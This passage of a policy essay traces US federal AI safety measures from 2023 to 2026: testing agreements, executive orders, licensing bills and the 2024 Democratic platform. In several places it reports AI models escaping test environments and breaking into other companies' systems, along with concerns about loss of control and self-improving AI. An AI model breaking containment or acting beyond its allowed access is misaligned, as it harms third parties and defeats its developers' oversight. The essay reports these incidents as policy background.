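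### The AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, which Harris announced in London, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The White House said the institute would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, watermarks and privacy. This remit matched the "full spectrum" in Harris's speech, but in practice the institute concentrated on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities.

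The institute depended on companies' cooperation because it could not make them hand over a model, fix a problem or delay a release. On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development.

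The agreements filled a gap in Biden's order. Its reporting duty let officials compel companies to describe their tests, but officials could not examine the models themselves. The agreements gave government scientists that access, so they could check a company's work and use knowledge about weapons that private firms are not legally allowed to have. That probably made the agreements attractive to the companies too. But both companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide had no reason to sign.

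House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 cited federal work on AI safety as a reason not to pass a state law. The institute's work was a poor substitute for SB 1047's legal duties because it depended on the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it tested.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which he issued on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes a nearly 40-page document focused mainly on frontier models. Most of its aims were competitive: to attract foreign talent, build power plants and data centers, protect American companies from spies, and get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

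The memorandum's safety provisions gave the institute a firmer place in government. It became the main point of contact for AI companies on testing, and one senior official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two frontier models for national security threats before their release, and to publish guidance for developers on managing risks. It also had to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

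Testing under the memorandum was still voluntary for private companies, because a memorandum to agencies does not oblige them to cooperate. According to CSIS, national security adviser Jake Sullivan argued that safety work would speed up adoption, since agencies hesitate to use systems they do not trust. This was a clever way to promote safety to people worried about China, but it also tied the institute's work to a goal that a later president could pursue without that work.

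The timing was unfortunate. The 180 days ran until April 22, 2025, three months after the next president would take office.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records the revocation as item (ggg) of a longer order. Days later, Trump signed another order telling officials to review every agency policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

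| Measure | Legal force under Biden | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | Compulsory | Trump revoked the instruction behind it before Commerce had finished the permanent rule |
| DNA screening | A condition of federal research grants | Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the standards in May 2025 |
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | Binding on agencies | The budget office wrote new rules in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and safeguards for "high-impact" uses |
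| Guidance on hiring, housing and work | Mostly explained existing law | Subject to Trump's review, though the underlying laws remain |
| AI Safety Institute | No power over companies | Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum | Binding on agencies | Subject to Trump's review, as an action taken under Biden's order |

The institute lost the word "safety" from its name but kept much of its work on catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and look for demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under the Republican administration, its announced tasks no longer included algorithmic discrimination, the part of its work that had most in common with Democratic campaign messages.

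In 2026, Trump moved partway back toward federal testing. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a voluntary system for examining models with advanced hacking abilities. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration settled the details of the hacking tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

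The new system goes further than Biden's reporting duty in one way, because the government can examine the model itself. But its tests cover only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. It also shifts power away from the institute's successor, since the NSA decides which models are covered and NIST only advises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. The standard is classified, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that the framework for companies was still unpublished in mid-October.

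There is dispute over how voluntary the system is. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary "in name only". This argument gained some support in June, when the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, called the move chaotic. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without published rules. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a test. The administration still presents its approach as cooperation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the administration announced another executive order and an accord with industry, and that the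 vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Both Biden and Trump needed statutory authority to impose rules on AI developers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Biden found a statute that let him demand information, but he neither found nor claimed to have one that let him set safety standards for frontier models.

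The order partly meets the second of the four issue-ownership tests, whether Democrats proposed binding rules for catastrophic risk. It required disclosure from the companies most likely to build dangerous models, and officials carried out the first survey within three months, while Congress passed nothing. But disclosure was all it required of them, and the requirement lasted less than 15 months. A reporting law would have been much harder to undo, because Republicans held 53 Senate seats in January 2025 and would probably have needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate on a repeal.

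## Bills by Democrats in Congress

Only Congress could give officials the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Democrats controlled the Senate's agenda in 2023 and 2024, but any bill also had to pass the Republican House. In those two years, small bipartisan groups of senators twice proposed requiring developers to get a government license for powerful models, but neither proposal reached a vote. The Senate did pass a bill on sexual deepfakes without objection.

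### The Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework

Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology in 2023. At a hearing that May, Blumenthal read Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called job losses his own biggest long-term nightmare. In July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to the subcommittee that within two or three years AI could let many more people carry out a large biological attack.

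The two senators published a short framework in September. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), included in AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals, would have required developers to get a license if they made "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

To get a license, a company would have had to register its models with an independent oversight body, test them before deployment, manage their risks and the data they used, and report incidents. The body could have audited applicants and might have shared enforcement with state attorneys general. People whose privacy or civil rights an AI system violated could have sued. Companies could not have defended themselves with Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

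The framework names harms including sexual deepfakes, child abuse images, election interference and civil rights violations, but it does not mention biological weapons or mass deaths, despite Amodei's testimony. It still belongs among the proposals on catastrophic risk because an agency that can withhold a license from the developer of a future model like GPT-4 can require tests for weapons knowledge. The senators left the decision to require such tests to the agency.

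Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No licensing bill followed in that Congress. In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

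### The framework of Romney, Reed, Moran and King

In April 2024, another four senators proposed a plan that covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI, leaving out present harms. They were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, quotes him on "key catastrophic challenges posed by AI", so at least one Democrat was naming the risk plainly before the campaign was fully under way.

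The senators borrowed Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model also had to be general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) gives duties for each stage of a model's life:

- Companies that sold or rented out very large amounts of computing would vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and report big purchases.
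- Developers would notify the overseer before training, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft.
- Before release, developers would need a license, and the overseer could consider only whether the safeguards against those threats were sufficient.

The license would come in tiers. A low-risk model might get permission for open release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators suggested four possible overseers, which were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency committee.

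The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival, identified a weakness in this narrow focus in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It praised the senators for addressing extreme risks but warned that a very capable system could cause a catastrophe if nobody could reliably control it, even when its users meant well. A model that was useless to terrorists but liable to escape its developer's control could have received a license under the framework. Biden's order had at least listed evading human control among its examples.

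The senators weakened their plan when they turned it into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which Romney introduced on December 19, 2024. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined as a sponsor, and the group added radiological threats to those covered. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, a new office in the Commerce Department would have written a "take-home test" for developers to evaluate their own models. An under secretary would then have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. The April plan would have barred the sale of a model until officials approved it, but under the bill officials would have needed a reason to reject one. Developers that broke the rules would still have faced penalties.

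The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) went to the Commerce Committee and expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. Romney, who was retiring, had offered it only as a starting point for the next administration. Three of the five sponsors caucused with the Democrats, but the lead sponsor was a Republican, and most Democrats never had to take a position. Bipartisan sponsorship probably gave the idea its best chance of becoming law, but it also made it harder for Democrats to present the idea to voters as their own.

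### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, could have brought either licensing plan to the Senate floor, but he chose to build agreement first. With Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Technology executives, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, attended the first forum with labor and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised their hands.

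The sessions that followed focused more on present harms. Schumer's group held separate forums on jobs, on high-impact uses such as health care and finance, on elections, and on privacy and liability. On one day in December, it held a forum on what Schumer called "doomsday scenarios" and another on national security.

Romney's group addressed its April framework to these four senators. On May 15, 2024, the four senators published a 31-page roadmap that proposed no binding rules for either kind of harm. They encouraged Senate committees to work out when the government should require testing before a model's release, and to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. On present harms, they encouraged the committees to fill gaps in the laws against AI bias and to consider legislation on sexual deepfakes. Their most concrete recommendation was to spend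 at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense.

Civil-rights groups objected to how the roadmap balanced spending against protection. Rashad Robinson, then president of the racial justice group Color of Change, said it showed that Schumer wasn't taking AI seriously. The AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and allied organizations argued in a "shadow report" that the senators had listened too much to industry, and had promised companies billions while offering people harmed by biased systems little beyond further study.

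Critics were right that Schumer's roadmap lacked enforceable rules on present harms, but it treated catastrophic risk no better. It did not propose licenses for frontier models and only suggested that committees consider testing. Schumer had put both subjects on the agenda but left the hard decisions to others. The committees made some progress on present harms. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, including one that would have banned deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates. None of the three passed the full Senate.

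### Bills on discrimination and sexual deepfakes

Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act on September 24, 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Markey's bill would have applied to algorithms that help make important decisions about people's lives, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, health care and criminal justice. Markey and Jacobs had wanted Harris to talk about these decisions in London.

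The bill would have covered algorithms based on the decisions they were used for, regardless of how much computing they required. It would have applied to a simple program that ranks apartment applicants, but not to a giant model that nobody used for such decisions. It would have barred companies from selling or using a covered algorithm that discriminated, including one that unintentionally put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Companies would have had to check for discrimination before deployment and assess the results afterward, with independent auditors examining systems that might cause harm. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and injured people could have sued.

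The bill went to the Commerce Committee, as Romney's would three months later, and did not advance further. Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it in December 2025.

Markey had also worked on bills about catastrophic risks. In 2023 he had introduced one with Lieu, Beyer and a Republican to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. He had also worked with Republican Ted Budd on a bill ordering the health department to assess whether AI could help someone develop a pathogen. Both bills dealt with what the government should do, but his toughest proposed rules for private companies targeted discrimination.

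The deepfake bill was the DEFIANCE Act, introduced in January 2024 by Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee. Its Republican sponsors included Hawley and Lindsey Graham. The bill would let people sue anyone who knowingly made a realistic sexual fake of them without consent and intended to share it, or who knowingly shared one. A victim could win $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to an assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in July 2024. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York led the House version, which did not get a vote that year. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026.

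| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who would enforce it | What happened by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Building a model like GPT-4, or one for a high-risk use | An independent oversight body, perhaps state attorneys general, and private lawsuits | No licensing bill |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework and bill | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A new Commerce Department office, in the bill | Died in committee |
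| AI Civil Rights Act | Using an algorithm in an important decision about someone | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private lawsuits | Died in committee |
| DEFIANCE Act | Making or sharing a sexual deepfake without consent | The victim, in court | Passed the Senate, then died in the House |

In this small sample, a bill's burden on industry predicts its fate better than the kind of harm it addressed. The DEFIANCE Act, in the last row, got further than the other three. It required no license or audit, created no agency, and targeted people who had no lobbyists, while the others would have imposed continuing duties on businesses. Its focus on present harms doesn't explain the difference, because the AI Civil Rights Act also addressed present harms and got no further than the licensing plans.

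### Beyer and the one-in-a-thousand chance

Few members of Congress discussed extinction as directly as Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had begun a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. Beyer argued that Congress shouldn't ignore the possibility that AI could end humanity when thoughtful people such as Hinton worried about it. Even if the chance was only one in a thousand, he said, events that unlikely do happen, and he gave hurricanes and other storms as examples.

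The arithmetic supports Beyer's argument, since with about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means 8 million deaths on average, even without counting future generations. The comparison with storms is weaker, because forecasters have long records of storms and nobody has a record of extinctions caused by AI. Beyer used the figure to make a point, not as an estimate. A skeptic could accept his reasoning but put the true chance at one in a billion, which would mean eight deaths on average and little reason for new laws. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely extinction is, and Beyer replied that expert concern makes it too risky to assume the chance is tiny.

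Beyer's main bill on powerful models at the time was much more modest than his argument. In December 2023, he and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers disclose about their models and training data. Disclosure could help a researcher find bias or a copyright holder find stolen work, but the bill would not have stopped anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

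### How federal safety bills returned in 2026

Trahan took the lead among House Democrats in 2026, at first by working with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On June 4 the two published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have faced audits every six months.

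House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These critics faulted Trahan for the loss of state protections, while a safety group quoted by Roll Call complained that the draft's federal rules did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

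Obernolte, Trahan and four others tried again on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors still wanted national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

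The debate then moved toward the danger MIRI had found missing in 2024. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*).

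In September, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, went much further. His bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote that month that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years and that researchers were losing control of AI agents (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In 2024, while running for the Senate, Schiff had put his name to an AI bill that dealt instead with disclosing the copyrighted works used in training.

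Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House did not vote on any of them, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan and Beyer publicly urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

### Three proposals on the table in December 2026

By December 4, Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier models, besides Representative Ro Khanna's bill for a federal AI regulator. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

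All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much a developer would have to do before releasing a model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
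| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Schiff's bill comes closest to the licensing system in Romney's 2024 framework. Hashim and colleagues think it would put into law what the Trump administration already does informally, which may make the bill harder for Republicans to dismiss. Trahan's reliance on outside testers has a similar advantage, since a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But as in finance, auditors have a reason to go easy on developers if those developers choose and pay them.

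The SAFE AI draft avoids that problem by putting federal evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because a model can break into another firm's systems while its developer is still testing it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the victims of a break-in, who have no contract with the developer to rely on.

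Unlike the other two bills, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In practice, the center could forbid a company to hand AI research over entirely to AI. People who worry about human extinction often fear this scenario most, because systems that improve themselves could advance faster than anyone can check them.

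The draft's weak point is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most of the other rules would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the law in June 2027, those rules would start in December 2028, after that year's presidential election.

Jacobs, Trahan and Lieu had all signed the October 2023 letter to Harris, which mentioned global security only in passing. Three years later, each was leading a bill on frontier models. They could have done this without changing their minds about bias. Announcing the draft's outline in November, Jacobs complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). She could now argue from real incidents,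 as opponents of biased algorithms had done for years, and had less need to persuade colleagues with hypotheticals about unlikely events.

The second change concerns preemption. In June, Trahan was willing to suspend state laws to get a federal deal, but her revised bill, like the other two, would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision removes the main reason House Democrats gave for rejecting her first draft, but it may lose her Republican votes. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, seems comfortable with that trade-off and praised the revised bill for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards.

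### What the new Democratic majority has promised

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be among the new House members.

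So far, members have promised investigations more firmly than laws. Their stated targets include AI companies, chip sales to China, data centers, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Markey joked on election night that they would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. Hearings could expose how companies handle dangerous models, but members will have many other subjects to cover.

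Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea because it would take work away from their panels. Their objection concerns jurisdiction, not the merits of safety rules, but it could still slow a bill that already needs approval from several committees. In the Senate, Schumer kept the leadership on December 1 by defeating Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports the joint committee.

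Democrats could not pass these bills alone even if they were united. They are four votes short of the 60 usually needed in the Senate and, if every House member voted, 31 short of the 290 needed there to override a veto by Trump. Trahan argues that Democrats shouldn't wait for the 2028 election to deliver AI guardrails. They may be able to act faster through the states, where the party now holds 30 governorships, its first majority since 2011.

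## The 2024 platform and the Harris campaign

The members of Congress who wanted licenses for powerful AI models had little effect on what Democrats told voters in 2024. Only one pledge in the party's platform came close to addressing catastrophic risk, and it would have required nothing of AI companies. As the nominee, Harris said even less about AI's dangers. She presented AI mainly as a race the United States had to win against China, and in her main statements she left out even the present harms she had described in London.

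### Eight pledges on AI

The platform that the Democratic National Committee (2024) gave to convention delegates has a seven-paragraph section on AI, about 400 words long. The section begins with benefits such as curing diseases and predicting the weather. It then turns to present harms, saying that people are already using AI to "clone voices, commit fraud, institutionalize bias, and undermine democracy". It never mentions biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control, although Biden's executive order, which the platform calls a landmark, covers all three.

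Much of the section describes what the administration had already done. The rest contains eight promises:

| Pledge | Kind of harm | Binding rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Give workers a voice in how AI is used in their workplace | Present | Not stated |
| Make sure workers share fairly in AI's economic gains | Present | Not stated |
| Ban voice impersonations | Present | Yes |
| Heighten protections in health care, finance, education, housing and transportation | Mostly present | Possibly |
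| Advocate for safe and secure AI development | Either | No |
| Prioritize funding for research that advances AI safety | Either | No |
| Develop, test, buy and use AI responsibly across the federal government | Either | On agencies, if at all |
| Invest in the AI Safety Institute's work on evaluating dangerous capabilities | Mostly catastrophic | No |

Four of the eight pledges deal with present harms, one is mostly about catastrophic risk, and three could address either. Only the ban on voice impersonations clearly calls for a binding rule. The protections for health care and the other critical sectors might have needed regulations too, but the drafters did not say whether they meant that or more guidance. Counting the two promises to workers as one would give seven pledges but the same result.

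The platform's one firm promise on AI, a ban on voice impersonations, was also its least developed. Biden had called for the ban in his State of the Union address that March, and the platform repeated the idea in a few words without saying whom it would cover. Read literally, it would outlaw a comedian's act. Congress would presumably have written exceptions, but the drafters had clearly not worked out a law.

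The pledge on the AI Safety Institute is harder to classify because it uses the term "dangerous capabilities" and the surrounding text doesn't explain it. AI researchers usually use the term to mean abilities such as helping someone make a weapon, breaking into computers or escaping human control, but most voters would not know that. The AI section therefore does worse than Harris's London speech on the first issue-ownership test, which is whether it names catastrophic risk clearly.

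The platform also made existing protections sound stronger than they were. It said the administration had created the institute to set "rigorous standards for extensive testing of powerful AI models" before public release. Testing was voluntary, but a reader could easily conclude that a model had to pass a government test before a company could sell it.

The AI section comes in a chapter on Biden's "unity agenda", a set of problems that the drafters said Americans shared, such as opioid addiction, cancer and care for veterans. The drafters still attacked Trump's record in the passages on those three problems, but they did not mention him in the AI section, even though Republicans had just promised to cancel Biden's order.

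The platform's drafters had good reason to treat AI as common ground, since any federal law would probably need Republican votes. But they left out an obvious contrast with Republicans, and a party that wants voters to see it as better on an issue has to tell them what the other party would do worse.

### AI in the rest of the platform

The platform's foreign policy chapter has several more lines on AI. Some cover competition, including limits on China's access to AI chips and military cooperation with Britain and Australia. On safety, the platform notes that the American and British safety institutes have agreed on a common approach. It promises that Biden will work with other governments, experts and companies so that AI brings progress without "new national security risks and societal divisions". In a sentence about cyber threats, it also promises to take the lead in writing "rules of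 the road" for AI.

The 2024 Democratic platform suggests that the United States and China might work together on "setting guardrails on the safe usage of artificial intelligence". The two governments had held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. An agreement could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because safety rules that bind only American companies don't cover dangerous models trained elsewhere. But the platform mentions guardrails only as an example of a new area for possible cooperation, and "safe usage" could mean something much narrower, such as keeping AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons.

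In the same chapter, the drafters used the word "existential" at least three times, always about climate change. They were evidently comfortable telling voters that something threatened humanity's future, but they did not describe AI that way.

### How much of the platform was Harris's

Democrats released the draft platform on July 13, 2024, and the platform committee approved it on July 16, while Biden was still the candidate. He withdrew five days later. Delegates adopted the text by voice vote on August 19, Weissert and Swenson (2024) reported in *Platform approved by Democrats still mentions Biden's 'second term'*. Democrats had not updated the text, which mentions Biden 287 times, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Kamala Harris fits with a Democratic platform* (2024). The AI section still describes what Democrats would do in his second term.

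A nominee's allies usually have a lot of influence over the platform. According to ABC News' *Days before convention, Democrats haven't updated their party platform*, the unchanged names suggested that Harris's team had less than usual. The platform also gave little insight into her own views, and she had not yet published a detailed list of policies. Weissert and Swenson note that nominees often depart from their party's platform.

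Harris did have ties to the platform, however. At least two of the 15 drafting committee members, Rohini Kosoglu and Josh Hsu, had worked for her. She said in general terms that she supported the administration's main goals, and most of the platform's conclusions endorsed its work. The Trump campaign called the document "Kamala's party platform", but it had an obvious interest in tying her to an unpopular president.

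It seems fair to treat the AI section as a position Harris accepted but did not write. It is good evidence that she had no strong objection to banning voice cloning or giving the institute more money, but poor evidence of what she would have put first. It provides almost no evidence of whether she would have wanted binding rules for frontier models. The drafters wrote for a president who had already chosen to rely on an executive order, and a new president might have wanted a law.

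### The complaint about enforcement

The most pointed criticism of the section came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety laws. In *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), published two days after the vote, the center praised Democrats for recognizing AI's promise and peril and for wanting to act fast. But it noted that the AI pledges, apart from the ban on voice impersonations, seemed to have no means of enforcement.

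The center argued that even if most companies follow voluntary safety guidelines, at least one will race ahead for profit and fame. More money for the AI Safety Institute would produce better guidelines but would not change that incentive. The center noted that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to prevent food poisoning or keep airplanes in the air. It wanted Congress to pass a law that applied to every developer, so that a careful company would not lose business to a careless one.

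The center also said that Democrats clearly knew AI could cause a catastrophe. As evidence from outside the platform, it quoted Schumer, who had asked at one of his forums whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen, and Beyer's remark about a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. These quotations show that some leading Democrats had thought about the danger, which makes its absence from the platform's AI section more striking.

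Democrats had already gone beyond voluntary guidelines. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the platform's drafters endorsed it. The platform's pledges were still inadequate, because reporting could not stop a dangerous release and the next president could cancel the order. The drafters could have protected the reporting requirement by promising to write it into law, but they did not.

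In the same chapter, the drafters made specific promises about other technology. They pledged to ban targeted advertising to children and to "fundamentally reform" Section 230, the liability shield for websites. This weakens the possible defense that they left out mandatory AI safety tests because platforms state goals and leave the details to Congress.

A better reply is that Congress can't sensibly require companies to pass tests that nobody has designed. In July 2024 the institute was less than a year old and had not yet signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center's comparison with airplanes is also imperfect, because aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. With frontier models, officials would have had to decide what counted as safe with little experience of failure. On this view, it was right to fund benchmarks before legislating.

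But the drafters never said that a law would come later, so voters could not tell from the platform whether guidelines were the first step or the whole plan. Congress could also have acted without perfect tests, for example by requiring companies to write a safety plan and let outsiders check whether they followed it. The center named four senators who already accepted the need for mandatory outside evaluations: Blumenthal, Reed, Amy Klobuchar and John Hickenlooper of Colorado. They were four of the 51 senators in the Democratic caucus, which suggests that the platform reflected the party's position fairly well.

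The platform therefore fails the second issue-ownership test, which concerns binding rules. The center was right about that, although it gave Biden's order too little credit.

### The Republican pledge and what voters wanted

Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They also promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They named no danger from AI itself, and Trump had not explained what the replacement for the order would look like in practice, according to *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration*, an election guide by the law firm Mintz.

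Voters wanted more rules than either party was offering. Miller and Iyer report a Tech Policy Press/YouGov poll of 1,161 voters from July 24 to 26, 2024, in which 61% said the government should regulate AI more and only 8% wanted less regulation. Fewer voters wanted more regulation of cryptocurrencies (51%) or social media (42%). Support for more AI regulation was 72% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans.

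The 20-point gap between the parties contrasts with the AI Policy Institute's June poll, in which Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to prefer a careful approach to AI. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Asking whether government should "do more to regulate" also measures how people feel about government, while almost anyone can favor being careful. Even so, a majority of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, so Democrats could have campaigned on it with little risk of offending them.

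Democrats had less reason to think that supporting AI regulation would win them votes. Miller and Iyer thought technology policy was unlikely to get many people to vote or change whom they voted for. A person can want more AI regulation and still choose a president because of grocery prices. The poll also did not ask which harms voters wanted the government to regulate, so it does not show that they wanted rules on catastrophic risk in particular.

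### What Harris said about AI as the nominee

Harris mentioned AI in one sentence of her acceptance speech on August 22, 2024, promising that the United States would "lead the world into the future on space and artificial intelligence" (Harris, 2024). She then pledged that America would beat China in "the competition for the 21st century". Both lines came in a passage on national security, shortly after she had promised the world's "most lethal fighting force".

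Earlier in the speech, Harris listed people she had defended as a prosecutor and attorney general, including students scammed by for-profit colleges and seniors facing elder abuse. In 2023 she had connected that work with protecting people from AI. She did not make that connection in Chicago, though she could have mentioned that scammers now clone the voices of people's grandchildren.

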